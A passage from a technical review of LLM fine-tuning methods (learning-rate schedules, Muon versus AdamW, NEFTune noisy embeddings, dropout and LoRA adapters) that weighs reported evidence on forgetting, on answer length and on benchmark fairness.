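| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but Qwen3-4B made only 41% of the gain it made with ordinary SFT, and Llama-3-8B made 55%. Learning a house style mostly changes how often the model uses words that already have a reasonable probability, whereas an invented birthplace may start with a very low probability, so the weights have to move further to learn it.

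The last row uses a schedule that Prashant and colleagues call FINCH. They prove, under some smoothness assumptions and for plain gradient descent, that the forgetting in one step is at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. FINCH keeps $\eta\sqrt{L}$ steady by making the rate inversely proportional to the square root of a running average of the loss. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 nats, for example, the rate doubles. Training therefore starts cautiously, when the data are least familiar, and speeds up later.

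FINCH's results are impressive, but Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT by target score alone, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The schedule could also be risky when training repeatedly on a few hundred demonstrations. As the model memorises them and the loss approaches zero, the learning rate rises to a preset cap. Without the cap, the rate at a loss of 0.02 would be ten times the rate at a loss of 2.0.

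### Decay and the choice of optimiser

Some of the forgetting in long runs may come from keeping the learning rate high rather than from repeating the data. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs at a constant rate and compared the result with a run whose rate decayed. Validation loss was almost the same (0.13 and 0.14), but the constant-rate model scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the decaying-rate model, and did worse on the target task.

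The probe was a single run on one task, but its result agrees with the stress test on reasoning data, where a constant rate did more harm than cosine decay. A constant rate also lets the weights move roughly twice as far, so the probe doesn't show whether the extra distance or the large steps at the end caused the harm. A run with a constant rate at half the peak would help separate the two.

The optimiser may matter too. Unlike AdamW, the newer optimiser Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all the matrix's main directions. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two optimisers by fully fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for one epoch on each of their four tasks. They chose each optimiser's learning rate by validation loss, and Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's.

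Judged task quality was about equal for Muon and AdamW, but Muon's IFEval score was higher on all four tasks, by 0.09 on average. Each figure comes from a single checkpoint. AdamW's validation loss changed little across the learning rates tested, so a lower AdamW rate might have preserved more instruction-following at almost the same loss. Until someone tests that, the result justifies trying Muon but doesn't prove that it forgets less.

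### Fair comparisons with other measures

A poorly chosen learning rate can make almost any other measure look better or worse than it is. For example, Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model trains on its own answers under the guidance of a copy that has seen the demonstration. On the tool-use task, SDFT kept average general ability 10.1 points higher than SFT when they chose SFT's settings for target performance alone. When they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches for SFT, the gap was 0.9 points, and SFT's target score was only one point below SDFT's.

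SDFT still tolerated a wider range of learning rates, and on the bar exam it learned more while forgetting less, even after Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for retention.

A learning rate that is too low can be just as misleading. In one comparison, Lin and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for every method. Full fine-tuning averaged 53% on medical calculations, while low-rank adapters averaged only 18%. Adapters usually need much higher rates, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they learn when properly tuned.

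A fair comparison therefore requires testing each method at several learning rates and judging the results by the same rule, which should cover both the target task and general ability. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly meets this standard by testing SDFT, its rival method, at five or six rates.

Trying many rates is expensive, but Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search for ordinary SFT:

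1. Start with the smallest batch size and a rate in the middle of the range.
2. If general ability falls by more than two points, try lower rates. Otherwise, try higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time.
3. Keep the setting with the highest sum of target gain and change in general ability.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that rate, and repeat the search only if the sum improves.

When they applied this to their existing results, it needed four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for science and tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best sum on the bar exam.

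## Noisy embeddings and dropout

Noise regularises a model by randomly altering its input embeddings or internal activations, so that the model cannot rely on their exact values. It is easy to add, and one version, NEFTune, more than doubled a model's win rate in 2023. But that model's answers also became almost three times as long, and the gains on small datasets have been much weaker.

### The NEFTune algorithm

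A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, add random noise to these vectors during fine-tuning. Each training step has five parts:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the demonstration. A sequence of $L$ tokens gives $L$ vectors of $d$ numbers each.
2. For each of the $Ld$ numbers, draw a random value between −1 and 1, with all values in that range equally likely.
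3. Multiply the random values by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise.
4. Add the results to the embeddings.
5. Run the rest of the model on the noisy embeddings, compute the usual loss and update the weights.

In symbols, the model trains on

$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

Training adds new noise to the embeddings at every step, so the model never receives exactly the same input twice, even when a demonstration is repeated. No noise is added when the model answers users.

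For a sequence of $L = 100$ tokens, with embeddings of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers and $\alpha = 5$, the noise scale is $5/\sqrt{409{,}600} = 5/640$, or about 0.0078, so no number in any embedding changes by more than that. The length of the whole noise vector is about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9, whatever the values of $L$ and $d$. Longer demonstrations therefore get less noise per token: the noise vector for each token has a length of about 0.29 in a sequence of 100 tokens and 0.14 in one of 400.

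The noise is too weak to turn one word into another. Jain and colleagues added it to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and looked up the real token nearest to each noisy embedding. At the strengths they used for training (5, 10 and 15), the nearest token was always the original.

### Why noise penalises curvature

Suppose the loss $\ell$ depends on a single input number, and the noise moves that number up or down by the same small amount $e$. If the loss is a straight line there, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. If the loss curves upwards with curvature $h$, both sides gain $\tfrac{1}{2}he^2$, so noise raises the average loss.

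The same argument works for all $Ld$ numbers at once. The noise averages zero, so the slopes drop out, and its entries are independent, so only the curvature along each number remains. Each entry has a variance of $\alpha^2/(3Ld)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x')] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\alpha^2}{6Ld}\sum_i h_i = \ell(x) + \frac{\alpha^2}{6}\,\bar{h}$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature along the $i$th number and $\bar{h}$ is the average. Training with noise is therefore roughly like training without it on a loss that has a penalty for curvature. Doubling $\alpha$ makes the penalty four times as strong.

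Two experiments fit this formula. In the 2024 version of the paper, Jain and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for LLaMA-1-7B. The win rate was 48.5% without noise and 49.7% at $\alpha = 1$, where the penalty is 1/25 as strong as at $\alpha = 5$. It rose to 58.3% at $\alpha = 5$ and 62.0% at 10, then fell to 57.5% at 50 and zero at 100.

The formula also depends on the noise only through its variance, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Jain and colleagues found uniform noise slightly better than Gaussian noise (drawn from a bell curve), but their Gaussian noise was $\sqrt{3}$ times as strong. Yadav (2025) corrected for this in *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* and found almost the same average win rates on four datasets, 72.8% for uniform noise and 72.5% for Gaussian.

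However, the formula is of limited use for understanding transformers. It is accurate only for small noise, and it is unclear whether 5 or 10 counts as small after dozens of layers have processed the input. Curvature can also be negative in a deep network, in which case noise lowers the average loss. Finally, reducing curvature with respect to the inputs, which the formula describes, does not necessarily reduce curvature with respect to the weights, the kind of sharpness that seems to make models forget more.

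The penalty does not rule out memorisation either. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the correct one probability $p$, and the gap between their scores changes linearly with an input number, at slope $g$. The curvature of the loss is then $p(1-p)g^2$. The model can reduce it as intended, by becoming less sensitive to the input (lowering $g$), but it can also do so by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the curvature by 96% without changing $g$.

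Resistance to noise may not explain the better answers, either. An older method, FreeLB, trains the model on the small change to the embeddings that harms it most. If resistance were the whole explanation, FreeLB should do at least as well as random noise. In a test on LLaMA-1-7B, it raised the win rate from 62.3% to only 63.5%, whereas NEFTune raised it to 67.5%. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation of why their method, NEFTune, works.

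### The 2023 experiments

Most of the original experiments fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights for three epochs. The measure was the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the win rates for LLaMA-2-7B and the average gain across three random seeds, taken from the 2024 version of the paper.

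| Training set | Examples | Ordinary SFT | With noise | Average gain, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 29.8% | 64.7% | 35.8 points |
| Evol-Instruct | 70,000 | 70.3% | 79.6% | 10.2 points |
| ShareGPT | 70,000 | 68.7% | 76.3% | 5.7 points |
| OpenPlatypus | 25,000 | 62.0% | 70.6% | 9.0 points |

None of these datasets is small. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. On Alpaca, the gain was 35 points when GPT-4 judged the answers but 14 when ChatGPT did, and on ShareGPT it was less than one point by ChatGPT's scores. Jain and colleagues chose among three noise strengths using ChatGPT's scores on the same test prompts, so they picked the noisy model from three candidates but had only one ordinary model. This makes little difference on Alpaca, where the three strengths scored within 1.4 points of each other.

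Adding noise to the embeddings did not reduce the drop in win rate from longer training. With ChatGPT as the judge, ordinary training on Alpaca gave a win rate of 48.3% after three epochs and 47.5% after nine. With noise, the win rate fell from 62.6% to 58.1%.

#### Loss and overlap with the training answers

To test for overfitting, Jain and colleagues measured the loss of the Alpaca models with no noise added during measurement. The model trained with noise had a clearly higher loss on the training data than the one trained without it, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct. This suggests that it learned fewer details specific to Alpaca. But Evol-Instruct is a different dataset, so the result does not show whether the model got better at predicting new Alpaca responses.

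They also had both models answer the training prompts. The noisy model's answers shared far fewer words and phrases with the training responses, as measured by the overlap scores ROUGE-L and BLEU. Part of the difference may be due to length, because a long answer contains many words that a short reference response does not.

In the 2024 version, Jain and colleagues also added noise while the model was answering, and much of the training text reappeared in its output. The model had evidently memorised the text, and had reproduced less of it without noise only because clean embeddings differ from the noisy ones it was trained on. NEFTune is therefore not a reliable way to keep private or copyrighted demonstrations from leaking.

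### Longer answers

The main objection to these results is that noise makes answers longer, and judge models rate longer answers more highly. Alpaca's training responses average 270 characters. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, LLaMA-2-7B's answers to the test prompts averaged 375 characters, and after fine-tuning with noise they averaged 1,062. On the other three datasets, noise lengthened answers by about 50% to 60%.

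Jain and colleagues tried to get longer answers without embedding noise by asking for them in the prompt or preventing the model from stopping before 250 tokens.

| Model trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary SFT, prompted for long and comprehensive answers | 48.0% | 621 |
| Ordinary SFT, at least 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| With noise | 62.0% | 1,058 |

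The forced answers are as long as the noisy model's but score much worse, so length alone does not explain the gain. But neither control is a fair comparison. Prompting produced answers little more than half as long as the noisy model's, and blocking the end of an answer makes a model continue after it has finished, which is likely to produce padding.

There may also be a mistake in the table. Its win rates are supposed to come from GPT-4, but the noisy model's 61.99% is identical to a score that the 2024 version attributes to ChatGPT. ChatGPT rated the ordinary model much higher than GPT-4 did, at 48.5%. If the last row does come from a different judge, most of the apparent advantage over prompting could disappear.

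Other checks are more reassuring. The longer answers were no more repetitive in their first 50 words. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs of answers, the researchers themselves preferred the noisy model's answer 88 times and the ordinary model's 30 times, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, the noisy model's win rate was 75%. GPT-4 gave it 93% on the same pairs, so GPT-4 probably exaggerated a real preference. But people often favour longer answers too.

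Correcting the win rate for length would be a better test. This correction reversed the ranking when Kaur and colleagues compared long demonstrations with random ones. None of the NEFTune win rates given here are corrected for length.

A developer who wants longer answers can more simply fine-tune on long examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples. The 1,000-example model also won 46% of comparisons against a model trained on the LIMA demonstrations and lost 28%, although the two models' answers were similar in length. A version trained on rewritten responses with NEFTune ranked second on AlpacaEval 2.0 among models built on Llama-2-7B, but because it combined both changes,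 the ranking does not show how much the noise contributed.

For many small projects, longer answers are a fault. Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from overfitting to formatting, exact wording and length, but a developer teaching a house style wants the model to learn these features. If her 500 demonstrations are short and the fine-tuned model writes answers four times as long, it has not learned the style, even if a judge prefers the longer answers.

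### Results on smaller datasets

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared NEFTune with their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets of 1,030 to 13,533 examples. The table gives scores without and with noise on both versions of AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench. MT-Bench uses a judge model to grade answers out of ten. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers with GPT-4's, so its win rates are much lower than the first version's.

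| Training set | Examples | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1% → 30.5% | 2.6% → 2.4% | 4.77 → 4.79 |
| Dolly, filtered | 2,996 | 13.4% → 14.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 4.23 → 4.42 |
| Alpaca, filtered | 5,305 | 16.3% → 21.4% | 2.5% → 2.4% | 3.62 → 3.50 |
| Dolly, filtered | 9,229 | 21.5% → 31.6% | 2.3% → 2.8% | 4.33 → 4.21 |
| Selected for TyDi QA | 13,533 | 5.1% → 8.4% | 1.9% → 2.6% | 4.08 → 4.19 |
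| Selected for MMLU | 13,533 | 4.4% → 6.2% | 1.2% → 1.1% | 3.86 → 4.06 |
| Selected for BBH | 13,533 | 36.2% → 39.8% | 2.4% → 2.9% | 4.78 → 5.05 |

On AlpacaEval 1.0, noise improved results on six of the seven datasets, and the average gain across all seven was 3 points. The only gain comparable with those of 2023 came from a dataset of 9,229 examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the average gain was 0.2 points. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 2.5%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

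The two smallest datasets, the closest in size to a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, show almost no benefit. LIMA's responses are long (those from Stack Exchange average more than 500 tokens), so the model may already have been writing answers as long as the judge liked. Alpaca, where the original gain was largest, has short responses. This pattern fits the idea that much of the gain comes from length, although the datasets also differ in quality and subject.

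### Symmetric noise

Yadav's variant, SymNoise, draws −1 or 1 at random for each number in the embeddings and scales the result to match the average strength of NEFTune's noise. It trains on two copies of each demonstration, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. After training on Alpaca, LLaMA-2-7B won 69.0% of comparisons with SymNoise, against 64.7% with NEFTune. The average gain over NEFTune on four datasets was 2.5 points.

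According to Yadav, SymNoise controls curvature more strictly because it pushes the model to give the same output on both sides of the original input. But a function can have equal values on both sides of a point and still curve sharply there, as at the bottom of a steep valley.

The expansion suggests a simpler explanation, which is that SymNoise's gradients are less noisy. Averaging the loss over the two copies gives the same curvature penalty as NEFTune, but the slope terms cancel exactly in every step instead of only on average. Each step also processes twice as many sequences, so a fair control would give NEFTune two independent noisy copies. Yadav's closest control has one copy and apparently stronger noise. SymNoise also produced longer answers than NEFTune, with length rising from 1,062 to 1,186 characters on Alpaca and from 1,404 to 1,700 on Evol-Instruct.

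The main result of Yadav's 2025 conference paper already appeared in the 2023 preprint *SymNoise*, which used OPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, models from 2022 and 2023. The evidence for noisy embeddings therefore comes from old base models, and developers working with a current instruction-tuned model should treat NEFTune as untested until they have compared runs with and without it.

### Dropout

Dropout adds noise inside the network. At each training step, it sets a random share $p$ of the numbers in an internal vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate:

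$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i$$

where $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With $p = 0.1$, for example, a value of 2 becomes 0 in a tenth of steps and 2.22 in the others, so its average is still 2. Like NEFTune, dropout applies only during training.

The variance of this noise is $h_i^2\,p/(1-p)$, so stronger signals get more of it, whereas NEFTune treats every number in the embeddings alike. The noise is also large. At $p = 0.1$ its standard deviation is a third of the signal, so an expansion for small noise is only a rough guide in a deep network. For a single linear layer with squared error, however, the effect is exact:

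$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j \tilde{x}_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

Like weight decay, the last term penalises large weights, but it penalises those on strong inputs most. Uniform noise of variance $s^2$ on the inputs of the same layer instead adds $s^2\sum_j w_j^2$, which is ordinary weight decay.

#### Where to put it

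In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector passed up the network. Zhou and colleagues applied their rising dropout to these residual connections, following InstructGPT. The rate rises linearly from 0 at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top (0.2 in smaller models). With the 0.3 maximum, the factor $p/(1-p)$ in the formula for the linear layer would be 0.18 halfway up, where the rate is 0.15, and 0.43 at the top. This schedule may help because it disturbs the early layers least, and every later layer depends on them. But Zhou and colleagues varied only the data in their ablations, so they did not show that dropout helped.

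Low-rank adapters, which add a trained change to frozen weights, allow another arrangement. Developers usually apply dropout only to the input of the trained part, so the original weights still receive the full signal. If $\delta_j$ is the change to weight $j$, the extra term in the linear example becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \delta_j^2 x_j^2$$

Dropout inside an adapter penalises distance from the starting weights because it pulls only the change in the weights towards zero. Ordinary dropout pulls the whole weight towards zero, including the part that came from pretraining, so adapter dropout should in theory better preserve the starting model's behaviour. This argument is exact only for a linear layer, and it does not establish how much forgetting a dropout rate of 0.05 or 0.1 would prevent in practice.

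#### A direct comparison with NEFTune

The 2024 version of *NEFTune* compares noise with two other regularisers. Jain and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay, and dropout rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 on the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 47.8% for the best dropout model, 48.0% for the best weight-decay model, 48.5% without any regulariser and 61.9% with NEFTune.

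Dropout evidently did not improve the win rate in this test. But the test did not include the residual dropout that Zhou and colleagues used, and it did not correct the win rate for answer length. If NEFTune's lead comes largely from longer answers, the comparison is a poor test of which method reduces overfitting more.

### Effects outside the target task

Apart from dropout inside adapters, these methods don't take the starting model into account. They could still reduce forgetting indirectly. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model which fits the demonstrations less tightly draws more on what it learned in pretraining. But the starting model was not trained on noisy inputs, so some of the change in its weights may only help it handle noise that users' inputs will never contain.

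The first evidence came from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, multiple-choice benchmarks that test science, common sense and general knowledge. In nine comparisons, noise changed scores by between −0.3 and +1.4 points relative to ordinary SFT. But multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage that appears in a model's own writing, as Joshi and colleagues found with high learning rates. Comparing against ordinary SFT also does not show how much ability both models had lost.

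Shi and colleagues made that comparison by testing the starting model and every fine-tuned model on 18 tasks, covering knowledge, languages, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. The starting model averaged 49.3. Across the seven datasets, ordinary SFT lowered the average by 2.2 points and SFT with noise lowered it by 1.9, so noise prevented only about a tenth of the loss. With the 5,305 filtered Alpaca examples, for instance, the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 38.8 to 26.8 with ordinary SFT and to 29.5 with noise.

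Shi and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the responses, did considerably better, lowering the average by only 0.8 points. Prompts are varied text that developers already have, so training on them may work partly as a weak form of replay.

The effect of noise on safety is harder to judge. On a group of tasks covering truthfulness, toxicity and ethics, noise changed performance by −3.9 to +9.3 points, depending on the dataset. None of those tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

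Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe, on Evol-Instruct. Noise raised its win rate from 74.4% to 81.7%. They warn that the model may have become worse at avoiding toxic output, but they did not rigorously evaluate toxicity or refusals.

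## Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Developers mostly use it to save memory, but many also expect it to reduce forgetting. LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning in some experiments and about as much in others. Differences in learning rate probably explain much of the disagreement.

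### The formula

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. For a matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ is usually a small number such as 16, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The entries of $A$ start at random values and those of $B$ start at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

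A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% as many as the matrix. At $r = 2{,}048$, the adapter would have as many weights as the matrix.

The starting values also determine the first step. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix, full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. An adapter's first step changes only $B$, because the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$, which is still zero. The resulting change to the matrix is

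$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A$$

The adapter's first update is the full fine-tuning step, rescaled and restricted to the $r$ random input directions in $A$. In later steps $A$ changes too, so the adapter can shift towards more useful directions.

### What the rank limits

The product $BA$ depends on at most $r$ directions in its input and changes at most $r$ directions in the output. With $r = 16$ and a 4,096-dimensional input, it has no effect on inputs in the 4,080 dimensions orthogonal to those 16 input directions. It therefore cannot make a change that needs more than $r$ independent directions, such as strengthening each of 4,096 features by a different amount.

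An adapter can still affect every prompt. Real input vectors combine many directions, and if every vector has a component along one of the adapter's 16 directions, the change affects them all. A rank-1 change could, in principle, make the model begin every answer the same way.

The rank also puts no limit on the size of the change, since $BA$ can grow until it outweighs $W_0$. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, study this in a toy model that repeats one attention head in every layer. The vectors that represent the tokens gather around a single direction $u_1$, the one that the head's value matrix amplifies most. They prove, under strong symmetry assumptions, that the tokens still gather around one leading direction after an update if

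$$\text{gap} + a > 2\lVert b \rVert + \lVert E \rVert$$

The gap is how much more the matrix amplifies $u_1$ than the next direction, $a$ is how much the update strengthens $u_1$, $b$ is how much it pushes $u_1$ sideways, and $E$ is its effect on the other directions. The leading direction turns by at most a constant times the ratio of the right side to the left. With a gap of 1, $a = 0$, $\lVert b \rVert = 0.1$ and $\lVert E \rVert = 0.2$, the ratio is 0.4. Doubling the update raises it to 0.8.

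The rank does not appear in this condition, so a large rank-1 update can do more damage than a small full-rank update. Koubbi and colleagues use the movement of token vectors as a stand-in for forgetting, and real models have many different layers, so the result is illustrative and does not predict how much forgetting a given adapter will cause.

A low rank does not prevent memorisation of a small dataset either. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI lab Thinking Machines, a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights, or about 2.7 million per unit of rank. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-1 adapter could store 5.5 million bits. The article also estimates that text typically takes about one bit per token to memorise, because the model already predicts much of it. The 750,000 tokens that Zhou and colleagues trained on would therefore take up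 about a seventh of a rank-1 adapter's capacity. A rank-16 adapter would have over 100 times the capacity it needs, which leaves a wide margin if adapters store less than 2 bits per weight.

### "Learns less and forgets less"

The belief that adapters reduce forgetting comes largely from one study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained the base model Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Their instruction data were about 110,000 programming examples (73 million tokens) and 395,000 maths examples (103 million tokens). They also continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages.

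"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every matrix in the transformer layers, after a search for a good learning rate for each method. The experiments on instruction data used separate models trained for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. The measure of what a model retained was its average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Guessing would score about 33%.

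The table gives their results for the programming examples. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that a program checks.

| Training | HumanEval after 4 epochs | Retained score after 4 epochs | Retained score after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $r = 16$ | 35.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| LoRA, $r = 64$ | 41.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| LoRA, $r = 256$ | 49.8% | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 51.2% | 41.4% |

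The adapters at ranks 16 and 64 learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, while the rank-256 adapter forgot less without learning less. Full fine-tuning needed eight epochs to reach 49.7% on HumanEval. By then its retained score had fallen to 44.6%, 18.5 points below the rank-256 adapter's retained score after four epochs.

In mathematics, the retained scores after 16 epochs were almost the same, at 56.7% for the rank-256 adapter and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off, scoring 64.1% on GSM8K after two epochs with a retained score of 59.9%. The adapter took four epochs to reach 62.5% with the same retained score.

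Adapters also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each programming problem and counted the distinct ones. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer than the base model, and the models trained with adapters were in between.

To find out why low-rank adapters learned less, Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the change that full fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, counting the directions needed to explain 90% of the change. During continued pretraining on code, this rank was 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical adapter. They point out that a good low-rank solution might still exist, since training may not favour low-rank solutions. They did not repeat the measurement on instruction data.

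Even the smaller instruction dataset had about 100 times as many tokens as Zhou and colleagues' demonstrations. A rank-16 adapter that fell short on 110,000 programming examples could be enough for 500 demonstrations of a house style. The amount of forgetting in 16 epochs on such large datasets is also weak evidence of how much to expect in a run of 100 steps.

### Less forgetting at equal accuracy

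A model that learns less may also forget less, so the low-rank results could simply reflect weaker training. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks. Adapters and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy, but loss on pretraining text rose less with adapters.

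They also examined the Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues, so the results for those models are not independent of the earlier study. The learning rates were the same.

#### Intruder dimensions

The two kinds of training changed the weights in different ways. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ (the singular value), and writes the result in one output direction $u_i$ (a singular vector). Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest parts. Adapters often added strong new parts that resembled none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. They find them in four steps:

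1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix into their parts.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each with every output direction of the original matrix, using the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and add up the counts over all the matrices.

A new singular direction can differ from all of a matrix's original ones because there are so many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that lies equally between all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each. Adding one random direction to a matrix, with a strength above the matrix's largest singular value, is enough to create an intruder direction.

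Adapters on Llama-2-7B had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none, and its weights resembled those from full fine-tuning.

Among RoBERTa adapters trained at different learning rates and for different numbers of epochs, those with more intruder dimensions almost always forgot more (rank correlation 0.97). The correlation was weaker in the Llama models, at 0.59. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

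$$W' = W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^\top$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the increase in pretraining loss shrank by 4% to 28% across six Llama adapters, while relative accuracy on the target task changed by between −2.7% and +0.5%. Weakening ordinary parts of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

Intruder dimensions therefore cause some of the forgetting in adapters, but most of the forgetting remained after this change. They help to explain why one adapter forgets more than another. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting with almost no intruder dimensions, so its forgetting must have another cause.

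#### When adapters forget more

The adapters' advantage over full fine-tuning reversed at high learning rates. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on one task at several rates. After five epochs, accuracy was similar across rates, but the adapters trained at the highest rates had many more intruder dimensions and had forgotten more than the fully fine-tuned model.

Adapters with the scale fixed at $\alpha = 8$ for every rank reached about the same accuracy as those with $\alpha = 2r$ but forgot more. The learning rate may explain the extra forgetting. In the runs with $\alpha = 2r$, the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate was constant. If the runs with $\alpha = 8$ followed the same rule, their high-rank adapters had a much higher learning rate than adapters of the same rank with $\alpha = 2r$.

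When the model learned six tasks in a row, its accuracy on earlier tasks also fell faster with adapters than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Shuttleworth and colleagues merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one, and intruder dimensions accumulated.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, another small model. Average forgetting across a sequence of tasks was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. Final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so some of the difference in forgetting may come from LoRA learning less.

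### The same damage to instruction-following

O'Neill and colleagues used a setup closer to that of a small project. They trained rank-64 adapters with $\alpha = 32$ on 5,000 examples, using nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and compared each with a matching fully fine-tuned model. After one epoch, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its reduction in loss. For example, if full fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.9 to 1.4 nats, an adapter at the median would lower it to 1.41.

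In runs of one to eight epochs, O'Neill and colleagues found that adapters got clearly better judged task scores than full fine-tuning on the leasing task and about the same scores on support. Validation loss rose after about two epochs with both methods, so the low rank did not prevent overfitting by this measure.

The adapters did not protect IFEval scores, which fell by similar amounts with both methods as the number of epochs increased. Riemer and colleagues also observed severe forgetting with adapters after training on only 1,000 examples.

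Thinking Machines ran a broader test of whether adapters learn less than full fine-tuning. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately for each. High-rank adapters followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Those with low ranks followed it at first, then fell behind at a step that depended on the rank, presumably when they ran out of capacity.

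The lab concludes from these results that an adapter must meet two conditions to match full fine-tuning. It must have enough capacity for the dataset, and it must apply to all layers, including the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. An adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices, even with the same number of trainable weights.

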